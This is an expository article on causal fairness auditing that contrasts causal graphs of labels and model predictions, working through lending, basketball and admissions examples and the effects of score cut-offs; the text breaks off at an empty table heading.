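# Causal graphs for predicted outcomes and counterfactual fairness

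## The variables and causal concepts a fairness audit uses

Causal fairness analysis is a branch of algorithmic fairness research that studies whether a protected attribute is a cause of what a model predicts, and if so by which routes. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which a prediction should not improperly depend. A causal audit tries to explain the differences in approval or error rates that a statistical audit measures between groups, which requires assumptions about what causes what. This explanation is closer to what the law requires, since US anti-discrimination law often requires a plaintiff to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity, as Plečko and Bareinboim note in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022).

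### From label to decision

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) works through the case of a lender predicting which applicants will default, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and race as the protected attribute, A. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Here it is default, defined in the data as failing to pay some debt for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The score is a number from 300 to 850 that ranks people by credit risk, though many models produce an estimated probability of the label instead. A cut-off turns the score into a yes/no prediction. Lenders commonly use 620 for prime-rate loans, so 600 means "too risky" and 640 means "safe enough". The symbol Ŷ stands for the trained model's output, whether a score or a yes/no prediction. The decision, D, is what the lender does with that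 output.

These four things differ, and an audit of one can mislead about another. The label in these records, "default," covers much more than default on the new loan a lender is considering. People who score 620 default on some account about 18% of the time, but on an individual new loan only about 2% of the time.

The cut-off can do more damage by turning a small gap in scores into a large gap in predictions. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose managers used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and whose new model uses gender as its only input. An accurate score is then 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system rejects all the women and accepts all the men, so a gap of two percentage points in the label and the score becomes a gap of 100 points in the yes/no prediction.

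A bank deciding on a loan also weighs the interest rate and its business strategy, so the same prediction can lead to different loan decisions. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) conclude that only the whole decision system can be fair or unfair, since a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it. That seems right about harm, but an auditor still has to pick one variable to analyse, and researchers do not always distinguish the prediction from the decision. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define Ŷ as a model's prediction of Y, yet in their loan example Ŷ is the actual decision to lend.

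### Three comparisons between groups

The usual statistical criteria need only A, Y and Ŷ.

- Demographic parity: the distribution of predictions is the same in each group, P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).
- Equalized odds: the distribution of predictions is the same in each group among people with the same label, P(Ŷ | A = 0, Y) = P(Ŷ | A = 1, Y).
- Calibration: the label is equally frequent in each group among people with the same prediction, P(Y | A = 0, Ŷ) = P(Y | A = 1, Ŷ).

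The last two criteria sound alike but conflict in practice. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that its scores violated equalized odds, and Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that they satisfied calibration. Both were correct. A predictor can meet both criteria only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or a label that is independent of A.

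### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and no loops. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A by following arrows forward, and a variable on a causal path from A to the outcome is a mediator. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow allows for one that may turn out to be zero.

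Drawing every arrow among dozens of variables is hard, so Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, that sorts variables into four groups. Two of these are the protected attribute, A, and the outcome, Y. Mediators, W, are variables that A may influence, such as education or employment. Covariates, Z, such as age, are variables that A does not influence but that may be correlated with A because they share a cause with it. The template assumes that no other hidden common causes link the groups.

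A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the background variables, U. These are unobserved factors that, together with the equations, determine the value of every variable in the model for an individual. An intervention on A, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged.

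Intervening on A differs from looking at people who happen to have that value of A. Loftus and colleagues use a linear model to show this. With all its coefficients set to 1, the model is

Z = U_Z,  A = Z + U_A,  Y = A + Z + U_Y,

where the background variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and A is a continuous quantity for convenience. Among people with an observed A of 2, the average of Y is 3, because a high A is evidence of a high Z, and Z averages 1 in that group. Set A to 2 for everyone by intervention, and Z averages 0 as it does in the whole population, so the average of Y is only 2. The extra point is association without causation.

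### One counterfactual, step by step

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same individual if another variable had been different. Suppose annual income X, in thousands of dollars, follows the equation

X = 40 + 10A + U,

with U symmetric around zero. An applicant belongs to group A = 0 and earns 45. What would this person have earned in group 1? Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure in three steps.

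1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the evidence. Since 45 = 40 + 0 + U, this applicant's U is 5.
2. Action: replace the equation for A by A = 1.
3. Prediction: recompute with the same U. Income is 40 + 10 + 5 = 55.

If the lender's model predicts repayment for incomes above 50, changing A would change its prediction for this applicant. Kusner and colleagues based the criterion of counterfactual fairness on this calculation. It requires that an individual's prediction would have had the same distribution if A had been different.

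Evidence rarely determines U exactly. Suppose U is now uniform between 0 and 1, and a person defaults whenever U is below 0.3 − 0.1A. If a person in group 0 defaults, an auditor learns only that U is below 0.3. In group 1, the same person would have defaulted if U were below 0.2, which has a probability of two thirds given the evidence. Step 1 therefore yields a distribution over U instead of a number, and the answer is a probability.

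A deeper difficulty is the choice of equation. If the income equation were X = 40 + 10A + (1 − 2A)U, whatever raises income in group 0 would lower it in group 1. Because U is symmetric, incomes in each group would have exactly the same distribution as before, and so would the results of any experiment that set A at random. But the applicant who earns 45 would now have earned 40 + 10 − 5 = 45 in group 1, and the lender's prediction would not have changed. Loftus and colleagues make the general point that structural equations with the same interventional distributions can imply different counterfactuals, and that data cannot test equations with unobserved variables without further untestable assumptions.

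### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Auditors usually start from a gap between groups and ask how much of it comes from direct, indirect and spurious effects. A direct effect runs straight from A to the outcome, an indirect effect runs through mediators, and a spurious effect comes from factors associated with A but not caused by it. Direct and indirect effects can work in opposite directions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) retells a classic case of a contraceptive pill that may directly cause thrombosis but also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis.

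Y(1) is the value Y would take if A were 1, and W(0) is the value the mediators would take if A were 0. The nested counterfactual Y(1, W(0)) separates the routes. It is the outcome if A were 1 but the mediators kept the values they would have had with A at 0. In the loan case, it is whether an applicant from group 0 would have defaulted if they had belonged to group 1 but kept their own income and job history. Nobody can observe this outcome, but a structural causal model assigns it a definite value.

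E₀ is the average over people who actually belong to group 0, and E₁ is the average over people who actually belong to group 1. The definitions of the direct, indirect and spurious effects below come from *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), with A replacing its symbol for the protected attribute.

| Effect | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E₀[Y(1)] − E₀[Y(0)] | A, and the mediators with it |
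| Direct | E₀[Y(1, W(0))] − E₀[Y(0)] | A only; mediators stay at W(0) |
| Indirect | E₀[Y(1, W(0))] − E₀[Y(1)] | Mediators only, from W(1) back to W(0) |
| Spurious | E₀[Y(1)] − E₁[Y(1)] | The group of people; A is set to 1 for both |

The observed gap, E₁[Y] − E₀[Y], equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect minus the spurious effect. The minus signs arise because the indirect effect measures the change from 1 back to 0, and the spurious effect is calculated as group 0 minus group 1. Other papers define the effects differently. For example, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) holds A at 0 on the direct route and moves the mediators from W(0) to W(1), so an indirect effect that is negative in the table can be positive there.

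Plečko and Bareinboim give a numerical model of university admissions based on a well-known case at Berkeley. A is 0 for women and 1 for men, and W is 1 for applicants to science departments. An applicant chooses science with probability 0.5 + 0.2A, and the university admits with probability 0.1 + 0.7W. Science is therefore the choice of 50% of women and 70% of men, and the university admits 45% of women and 59% of men, a gap of 14 points. If a woman's A were changed to 1 but her department choice stayed the same, her chance of admission would still be 45%, so the direct effect is zero. The indirect effect is 45 − 59 = −14 points. The model has no Z, so there is no spurious effect.

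In the story, a group of applicants sues, and its experts propose another model in which the university ignores departments and admits applicants with probability 0.1 + 0.14A. The gap is again 14 points, but all of it is now a direct effect of sex. A judge who saw only the gap could not tell whether the university considers only sex or does not consider it at all.

An average effect can also be zero when the individual effects are not. In another of their examples, a start-up favours young men over young women by 20 points, and older women over older men by the same margin. Half the population is young, so the average direct effect across everyone is zero, although the company uses sex in every decision. Averaging over a single group, as in the table, gives a nonzero effect in this example because women and men differ in age. If their age distributions matched, that average would also be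 zero.

All four definitions also apply to a prediction or a decision, with Ŷ or D in place of Y. The auditor then needs a graph of how Ŷ or D arises.

### Two causal stories behind the same data

The rival admissions models have the same gap, but the university admits 45% of women in the first and 10% in the second. A breakdown by department would also distinguish them. More data would therefore settle that lawsuit, although there are other cases that no amount of data can settle.

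In the lender example, let X be 1 for applicants with a long credit history, which 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have. In both groups, 10% of applicants with a long history default, as do 30% of those with a short one. The default rate is therefore 14% in group 1 and 22% in group 0. The model predicts default for everyone with a short history, which is 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 0.

One possible explanation for these figures is that being in group 0 shortens a person's credit history, for example because lenders used to reject its members. In that case X is a mediator, and changing A from 0 to 1 would cut group 0's default rate from 22% to 14% and its rate of predicted default from 60% to 20%.

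In another story, families in the two groups have tended to live in different regions, and the region determines how early people obtain credit. Group membership has no effect on X, so changing A would not change either of group 0's rates, and the whole gap is spurious. The two stories can produce the same frequency for every combination of A, X, Y and Ŷ, so any statistic an auditor computes from those four columns, including all three group criteria, would then have the same value in both.

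Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with a starker moral difference. In the first, the protected attribute A influences the label, and the label influences a feature X₂, such as financial activity. The most accurate score is A + X₂, which marks people up or down for their group. In the second, A influences a feature X₃, such as wealth, and the label depends on that feature alone, so the most accurate score is X₃. Only the first looks like profiling, but with suitable probabilities the label, A and the score have the same joint distribution in both cases. The score violates equalized odds in both. Correcting it removes group membership from the score in the first case but introduces it in the second, where the corrected score is X₃ − A. Access to the features also helps little, because X₃ equals A + X₂, so either feature can be computed from the other and A. *Avoiding Discrimination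 through Causal Reasoning* (2017) concludes that no criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of predictor, protected attribute, features and outcome can distinguish such scenarios.

This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. As Plečko and Bareinboim summarise it, observational data alone almost never determine the counterfactual distribution. The missing information has to come from outside the data, normally as a graph. A causal quantity is called identified when it can be computed from the available data and the stated assumptions. According to *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), all the effects in the table are identified under the standard fairness model, without any knowledge of the equations or of the distribution of U. The individual counterfactual of the applicant who earns 45 is not identified, since two sets of equations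 on the same graph gave 55 and 45. Even for the averages, the auditor must first decide where each variable belongs. The lender's data yield a total effect of −8 points on default if credit history is placed in W, but zero if it is placed in Z.

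## Why the label's causal graph may not describe the prediction

In both stories about the lender's data, the causal reasoning ended at default, the label Y. Causal graphs normally end there because people who know a field can say what makes borrowers default or students fail. But an auditor usually wants to judge the prediction Ŷ, which a computer calculates from whatever inputs it receives. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) argue in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* that researchers often treat Y and Ŷ as interchangeable, and that a causal audit of a prediction can then use a graph that doesn't describe it. They conclude that auditors should apply causal criteria to the label and, as a rule of thumb, judge the prediction by statistical comparisons. The distinction is sound and can change an audit's verdict, but their conclusion is harder to accept, as adding numbers to the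 lender example will show.

### The basketball example

The example has four variables: a basketball player's gender (A), height (B), position on the court (C) and total points in the season (Y). Gender affects height, height determines position, and position determines points:

A → B → C → Y.

The graph has no direct arrow from gender or height to points, so changing a player's gender or height without changing their position would not change how many points they score.

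Suppose an analyst trains a regression to predict points from gender, height and position. The prediction Ŷ is a function f(A, B, C) of these inputs, so its graph has an arrow from each of them to Ŷ. The arrows from gender and height have no counterpart in the graph of Y. Tang and colleagues say that this happens whatever loss function or optimisation method the analyst uses, because the algorithm uses the variables only as input features. Ordinary training doesn't include the information that height affects points only through position.

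The analyst could instead build a generative model, with an equation for each step that produced the data (height from gender, position from height, points from position). A prediction inferred by following those steps can have the same graph as the label, with the prediction in the label's place. This usually requires a structural causal model, which takes more knowledge to build than the graph alone.

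Because of the regression's extra arrows, the auditor can no longer assume that gender has no extra influence on the prediction. The arrows do not prove that it has any, since an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

### Four ways to audit the prediction

Tang and colleagues imagine a practitioner who wants to know whether Ŷ is counterfactually fair, and compare four strategies.

| Strategy | Graph the practitioner draws for Ŷ | How the model computes Ŷ | Mismatch |
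|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The label's graph, with Ŷ written in place of Y | Regression on A, B and C | Wrong arrows into Ŷ |
| 2 | The same graph | Inference along the label's graph | Arrows agree, but the equations may not |
| 3 | An ideal world's graph, where height and position both affect points, with Ŷ in place of Y | Regression on A, B and C | Wrong arrows, and a world that does not exist |
| 4 | Arrows from A, B and C to Ŷ | Regression on A, B and C | None |

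In the first three strategies, the practitioner does not know how the model works. Strategy 2 gets the arrows right by luck, but its equations may still be wrong. If the practitioner assumes that predicted points rise steadily with position, while in the builder's model they level off, the practitioner's equations will give a different counterfactual prediction for a particular player than the model would. In Strategy 3, the practitioner also confuses the world as it is with the world as it should be, which can mislead an audit of the label too.

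Strategy 4 is technically sound, but Tang and colleagues doubt that it is worth doing. They think one of the strongest reasons for using a causal criterion is to learn how outcomes arise in the real world. An auditor can learn that from the process that produces Y, but not from the process that produces Ŷ, which is only a regression.

They propose replacing Ŷ with Y in the published definitions of direct discrimination, indirect discrimination, counterfactual fairness and path-specific counterfactual fairness, and they require a graph of the process that currently produces the label. Counterfactual fairness then applies to a player's actual points instead of the predicted points. They call data that meet the chosen criterion "clean". To assess the prediction, the auditor assumes the data are clean and checks how the model uses them. This check uses demographic parity, equalized odds or individual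 fairness (similar predictions for similar people).

In a second example, a music school uses records of earlier admissions to help it admit violinists. An auditor first examines the data to find out whether earlier committees discriminated, then examines the prediction to find out whether this year's committee, given sound records, judges applicants without bias. Tang and colleagues present this order as a guide, and do not require an auditor to finish one stage before starting the next.

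### What the extra arrows do, in numbers

To see when the choice of graph matters, let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, in equal numbers, and measure everything else in arbitrary units:

B = A + U₁,  C = B + U₂,  Y = C + U₃,

where the background variables are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises height by 1, hence position by 1, hence points by 1. The total effect of gender on the label is 1 and the direct effect is 0.

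Suppose first that the regression has exact records of all three inputs and unlimited data. Given C, neither A nor B helps to predict Y, so the regression gives them zero weight and returns Ŷ = C. The extra arrows from A and B to Ŷ exist but have no effect. A practitioner following Strategy 1 would therefore reach the right answer despite having drawn the wrong graph.

In a real regression with a finite sample, the weights on A and B will be near zero but rarely exactly zero. Many analysts also penalise large weights to make a model more stable. A small squared penalty, which is a common choice, moves some of the weight from position to height and a little to gender.

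Now suppose that height is not on file and that the file holds only a noisy record of position,

C* = C + E,

where E is an independent error with variance 1. Among players of one gender, true position averages A and has variance 2 (from U₁ and U₂), while the record has variance 3. So two thirds of the variation in the record reflects real differences in position, and the best prediction starts from the gender's average and moves two thirds of the way towards the record:

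Ŷ = A + (2/3)(C* − A) = A/3 + 2C*/3.

Gender has no direct effect on the label, but it has a direct effect of 1/3 on the prediction, so a man and a woman with identical records receive predictions that differ by 1/3. A practitioner who used the label's graph for Ŷ would report a direct effect of zero, because that graph has no direct arrow from gender to the label.

The total effect is still 1, with 1/3 direct and 2/3 through the record. The total is unchanged because a regression that includes A and fits perfectly has an average prediction for each gender equal to the average label for that gender. Nothing in this model causes A, so the difference between those averages is the total effect. Strategy 1 therefore gives the right total here but the wrong breakdown. The predictor violates counterfactual fairness on either graph, because that criterion covers every route from A. The mistaken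 graph would mislead an auditor who asks about direct discrimination, or about one route among several.

The size of the error depends on the quality of the records. If the error in C* has variance v, the direct effect is v/(2 + v), which rises with v even though nothing about basketball changes. It is zero for perfect records, a half when v is 2, and close to 1 when the records are so noisy that the model has little besides gender to predict from.

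Other choices of inputs give other predictions of the same label.

| Inputs | Prediction Ŷ | Direct effect | Total effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C* | B/2 + C*/2 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| A, C* | A/3 + 2C*/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C* (linear regression) | 0.15 + 0.69C* | 0 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| C* (put straight into the label's equation) | C* | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

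When the data include height again, gender no longer has a direct effect on the prediction, but height affects it through a path that doesn't go through position, with a weight of one half. That would matter to an auditor who accepts differences due to position but objects to differences due to height. When the regression uses only C*, even the total effect on the prediction differs from the total effect on the label.

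The last row bears on the claim that inference can preserve the label's graph. Suppose the analyst has the correct generative model and the file contains A and C*. Sound inference first estimates the true position, using gender as evidence because the record is noisy. This gives A/3 + 2C*/3, the same prediction as the regression. To keep gender from having a direct effect, the analyst could put the record into the label's equation as if it were exact, but the mean squared error would rise from 1.67 to 2.00. Tang and colleagues say only that an inferred output *can* share the label's graph, and it does in their example, where every variable is observed. But the difference between their two kinds of prediction seems to depend less on whether the model uses regression or inference than on which variables it is given.

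Using the wrong graph can also lead to a wrong verdict on counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a feature X = A + ε and the predictor Ŷ = X − A. In the basketball model, the corresponding predictor is C − A, which equals U₁ + U₂. Being male raises position by 1 and the predictor subtracts 1 for being male, so no player's prediction depends on gender. The label's graph has only the path from gender through height and position, without the direct arrow that cancels its effect, so a practitioner who used that graph would wrongly declare the predictor unfair. As Silva stresses, the cancellation for each individual depends on an untestable equation, of the same kind as the one for the applicant's income in the lending example.

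### Whether earlier papers confused the two

Tang and colleagues write that variants of Strategy 1 are not uncommon, and cite four papers, including the one that introduced counterfactual fairness. They do not show where each paper goes wrong, and the criticism fits some of them much better than others.

This objection does not apply to Kusner and colleagues. The observed variables in their causal model are the protected attribute A and the other features X, not the label, and a learning algorithm computes Ŷ separately from A, X and U. They make a similar complaint about a textbook example by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, which they say "conflates the predictor Ŷ with the outcome Y". They also say that the difference between Ŷ and Y allows them to deal with historical bias. If belonging to a group makes people default more often, a predictor that always matches the label is not counterfactually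 fair, but one built only from U is.

One of their examples would make no sense if the prediction shared the label's graph. An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars, X. People of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to be aggressive or to have accidents. A simple linear version is

X = A + U,  Y = U,

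with A equal to 0 or 1 in equal numbers and U of variance 1. Race has no effect on the label. A regression on X alone nevertheless gives X a weight of 0.8, so changing A would change the prediction by 0.8. A regression on both X and A returns X − A, which is U, and race then has no effect on the prediction. Kusner and colleagues call the predictor that ignores race unfair and the one that uses it fair. On the label's graph, where race has no route to accidents, both would pass.

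Their experiment on law students supports the same conclusion. They compared two predictors of first-year grades, one that used race and sex and one that did not, and found the second closer to counterfactual fairness. Both predicted the same label, so a graph of the label could not show this difference.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* also comes out fairly well. It models the predictor, which it calls R, as a variable that causes nothing else and whose direct causes are its inputs. That is Strategy 4. It adds that in practice R is not in the graph to begin with, because the analyst has yet to construct it. One of its procedures depends on this. A proxy P, such as a name, affects a feature X with strength β, and the predictor is

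R = λ_P P + λ_X X.

The effect of the proxy on the predictor is then λ_P + λ_X β, and the analyst picks the weight λ_P so that the sum is zero. This is possible only if the analyst can set the weight on an arrow into the predictor. The confusion probably comes from the paper's opening example, admissions at Berkeley, where R stands for a decision made by people. The graph in that example does describe the decision, so the problem there is more a loose use of the word "predictor" than a reuse of the label's graph.

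The charge has more force against *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which combines many causal criteria into one definition. *PC-Fairness* says that the causal model for the prediction "can be considered the same as" the model for the label, except that a predictor h replaces the label's equation. Taken literally, this is correct, and it implies new arrows because h takes the protected attribute and all the other features as inputs. But in the paper's worked example, a variable W reaches Ŷ only through two other features, as it might in a graph of a label, although h is supposed to receive W as well. The example also gives Ŷ its own background variable, with an unknown distribution. A trained classifier normally has no such variable, because the same inputs always produce the same output.

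The experiments in *PC-Fairness* also do not train a classifier. They generate a synthetic Ŷ from a randomly assigned structural equation. The paper's method computes the widest range of causal effects compatible with the data, and must allow for every possible mechanism behind Ŷ. An auditor who has the classifier already knows that mechanism and may get a narrower range by using it.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) makes a looser version of the swap, saying that one can define the same criterion for a classifier by "simply" replacing Y with Ŷ in the formula. The formula still works with Ŷ, but the causal graph behind it may not describe Ŷ, and the guide does not mention this.

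Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, draw a causal graph of recorded decisions, measure how much of the effect of sex runs along forbidden paths, and alter the data until little of it does. They argue that a model trained on the altered data will not discriminate, because they changed only how the decision depends on its causes, and the model learns that dependence. This argument assumes that the prediction has the same causal structure as the label, an assumption they also tested.

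The test used the Adult dataset, which has 65,123 records. Sex was the protected attribute, income was the label, and marital status was a feature the researchers considered unjustified to use. They set the limit for discrimination at 0.05. In the original data, the direct effect of sex was 0.025 and the indirect effect through marital status was 0.175. They repaired the training data with their own method and with another that alters the other features until nobody can infer sex from them. They trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, on each version.

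| Repair method | Direct effect, training data | Indirect effect, training data | Direct effect, predictions | Indirect effect, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Rival method | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.167 |

Zhang and colleagues' method kept both effects within the limit. The rival method's training data was just within the limit, but the indirect effect in the predictions was more than three times the limit, almost as large as in the original data. A decision tree gave nearly the same figures. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they drew a new graph for the predictions or reused the label's graph. If they reused it, their breakdown into direct and indirect effects may be affected by the same mismatch between the label's graph and the predictions.

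The same three researchers removed the ambiguity a year later. In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) write out two causal models. The first describes the population, where the label depends on its own causes and on background variables. The second replaces the label's equation with the classifier, a function of the protected attribute and all the other features, and keeps the other equations. They define discrimination in prediction on the second model. They show that it can persist even when the training data are free of discrimination, and that a repair to the data can guarantee non-discriminatory predictions only if it changes the labels and leaves the features alone. The rival method changed the features, so a model trained on its output has to make predictions about people whose features are unaltered. The paper described the correct graph and gave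 a reason to use it six years before the survey by Tang and colleagues.

### What an audit of the prediction is for

That leaves the doubt about Strategy 4. If the graph of Ŷ mostly records how someone set up a regression, why study it?

Most of the graph of Ŷ describes the world, as the graph of Y does. Both include the arrows from gender to height and from height to position. Only the last step differs, and an auditor with access to the model does not have to guess that step for Ŷ. To find the direct effect of A on Ŷ in the noisy-record example, the auditor can run the model twice on the same record, once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, and subtract one output from the other. The auditor cannot run this experiment on the label.

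The last step is also the part that an institution can change. Tang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their survey that practitioners control the process behind a predictor but often not the process behind the label. For example, a team cannot remove the effect of gender on height, but it can decide whether to include gender in the model. They also acknowledge that a prediction can be unfair when the label is fair. The red-car predictor is unfair in this way, and an audit of the label alone would not detect it.

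Their rule of thumb would catch some of these problems statistically. Because race has no effect on accidents, a gap in predicted accidents between racial groups would show up as a failure of demographic parity. The rule may lose nothing for total effects, because Zhang and colleagues prove that if A has no causes in the graph and no hidden factors link the variables, the total effect of A on a yes/no prediction equals the difference in positive rates between the groups.

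The rule does much worse for direct effects. In the basketball table, for example, gender has no direct effect on the predictor Ŷ = C but has one on Ŷ = A/3 + 2C*/3.

| Check | Ŷ = C | Ŷ = A/3 + 2C*/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails: average 1 unit higher for men | Fails: average 1 unit higher for men |
| Equalized odds | Fails: 1/3 higher for men with the same points | Fails: 5/9 higher for men with the same points |
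| Calibration | Passes | Passes |
| Direct effect of gender | 0 | 1/3 |

All three group criteria give the same result for both predictors. The equalized-odds gap is larger for the second predictor, but an auditor could not infer a direct effect from it, because the first predictor also has a gap but no direct effect. Individual fairness might distinguish the two if someone first decides that players with the same record count as similar regardless of gender. That decision requires most of the causal judgement that the rule of thumb was meant to avoid.

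Tang and colleagues are right that an audit of Ŷ cannot replace an audit of Y. The predictor Ŷ = C passes a test for direct discrimination, but if coaches assigned positions unfairly, its predictions would reflect the full effects of that unfairness. Only a study of how positions and points arise would reveal the unfairness. The auditor therefore needs two graphs, which can be identical up to the inputs, with one ending in the label and the other in the prediction.

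To draw the second graph, the auditor mostly needs to ask the model's builder for a list of inputs. Each input gets an arrow to Ŷ, and nothing else does. A record such as C* needs its own node, separate from the quantity it measures, because the model receives the record while real outcomes depend on the quantity. If the builder will not supply the list, the auditor has to guess, like the practitioner in Strategy 1. Testing several plausible sets of inputs would then be safer than reusing the label's graph, since the direct effect in the basketball model was zero or a third depending on which columns were in the file.

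## How far a prediction's disparities follow those of the label

In the basketball calculations, gender had the same direct effect on the prediction as on the label when the records were exact, but a different effect when they were noisy. Plecko and Bareinboim prove a general theorem about when these two effects match, which applies to the score before any cut-off. An auditor can use it to split a disparity in yes/no predictions into the part carried over from the label and the part added by the cut-off.

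### The standard fairness model with a prediction

The theorem assumes the standard fairness model, with its covariates Z and mediators W. An auditor adds the prediction Ŷ to the graph, with arrows from A, Z and W and none from Y. For the COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, Plečko and Bareinboim put age and sex in Z, and put juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in W. The auditor need not know whether juvenile offences affect the later charge, because the model does not specify the arrows within each group.

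But it forbids hidden common causes between the groups, except between A and Z. In the COMPAS case, this rules out hidden common causes of W and Y, such as heavy policing of some neighbourhoods that both lengthens people's records of prior offences and makes a new arrest more likely.

### Why the best score has the same effects as the label

Let S be the score that minimises the average squared error given all of A, Z and W. This is the average label among people with the same values of all three:

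S(a, z, w) = E[Y | A = a, Z = z, W = w].

According to the theorem, A then has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects on S as on Y.

Each of these effects is a difference between two averages of the form E[Y(a, W(a′)) | A = a″]. Here A takes the value a on the direct route, the mediators respond as if A were a′, and the people come from group a″. To compute such an average, start with the values of Z in group a″. For each z, take the mediators that people with that z have when A is a′. Then find the average outcome for each combination of a, z and w. If there are no hidden common causes, that last average is simply the one in the data, so

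E[Y(a, W(a′)) | a″] = Σ E[Y | a, z, w] P(w | a′, z) P(z | a″),

with the sum running over all z and w. The first factor is the score itself. Replacing Y by S therefore leaves the whole expression unchanged, and the effects must be equal.

In the lender example, the best score is 0.1 for a long credit history and 0.3 for a short one. If group membership affects credit history, changing A from 0 to 1 lowers both group 0's average score and its default rate from 0.22 to 0.14.

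Such a match doesn't make a score fair, because the best score also reproduces any discrimination in the label. The theorem doesn't hold for a score that isn't the best one, for instance if the builder withheld A or used too simple a model. For these scores, Plecko and Bareinboim add a separate term to their breakdown for the difference between A's effects on the actual score and on the best one.

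### Noisy records of a mediator

The theorem is also consistent with the noisy basketball records, even though gender there had no direct effect on points but a direct effect of 1/3 on the best prediction. If W is the recorded position, the player's true position is an unobserved cause of both W and the points scored, Y. The standard fairness model does not allow such a hidden common cause.

The last step of the derivation fails. Players with a high recorded position score more on average, but editing the record would not move anyone on the court, so the average in the data does not show what would happen if the record changed.

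The label's direct effect now depends on which mediator the auditor chooses. It is 0 if the mediator is true position. It is 1 if the mediator is the record, because none of gender's effect on points runs through the record. The formula instead returns 1/3 for the label, the same as for the score, because it uses the average of Y given gender and the record, which is the score.

The estimates agree perfectly, although only the estimate for the score is right. This agreement can mislead auditors, because the formula guarantees it whenever the score is the best one, whether or not the graph is correct.

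### What a cut-off adds

In the hiring example, a cut-off of 0.5 turned rates of 49% for women and 51% for men into 0% and 100%. Plecko and Bareinboim call the change that a cut-off t makes to a person's score the margin complement, M:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S,

where 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. In this example M is 0.49 for every man and −0.49 for every woman. The gap of 100 points therefore consists of 2 points from the score and 98 from the margin complement.

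By definition Ŷ = S + M for every person, and this remains true if A or the mediators change. Any effect on Ŷ is therefore the effect on S plus the effect on M. When the theorem holds, the effect on Y can take the place of the effect on S:

effect on Ŷ = effect on Y + effect on M,

separately for the direct, the indirect and the spurious effect.

The lender's model predicts default for everyone with a short history, as it would with a cut-off of, say, 0.2. M is then 0.7 for a short history and −0.1 for a long one. Giving group 0 the histories of group 1 lowers its average M from 0.38 to 0.06. The group's predicted default rate falls by 40 percentage points, of which 8 come from the label and 32 from the cut-off.

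A cut-off can also move a disparity from one route to another. Suppose that 50% of female and 70% of male applicants have a PhD (W = 1), and that a company used to hire with probability 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.5W, where A is 1 for men and 0 for women. It therefore hired 35% of the women and 55% of the men. The best score is at least 0.6 for anyone with a PhD and at most 0.2 for anyone without, so a cut-off of 0.5 selects exactly the applicants with a PhD. If W is instead a continuous measure of qualifications, spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.2 to 1.2 among men, the same cut-off selects 20% of women and 60% of men.

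| Contribution to the gap, in points | Label | Prediction, W a yes/no PhD | Prediction, W continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Indirect | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total gap | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the middle column the gap is the same as in the label, but all of it runs through the PhD. An auditor who compared only the total gaps would think the cut-off had changed nothing. Plecko and Bareinboim use a general version of this example and conclude that rounding amplifies the disparity on both routes. Their formula gives the last column, but their equations describe a yes/no PhD, which gives the middle column. A cut-off can amplify a direct effect or remove it, depending on how many people have scores close to the cut-off.

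Some methods for meeting equalized odds or demographic parity use a different cut-off for each group. Plecko and Bareinboim show that replacing a single cut-off with separate ones changes only the direct effect of A on the prediction. A lender who uses separate cut-offs to close a gap caused by an indirect effect is therefore offsetting that effect with a direct effect in the opposite direction.

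### Three datasets and two kinds of business necessity

Plecko and Bareinboim apply the breakdown to real records from a hospital, a court system and the US census, and they frame each audit with a hypothetical story about the people who commission it.

| Data | Label | Rule for a positive prediction | Effects on the label | Effects on the margin complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
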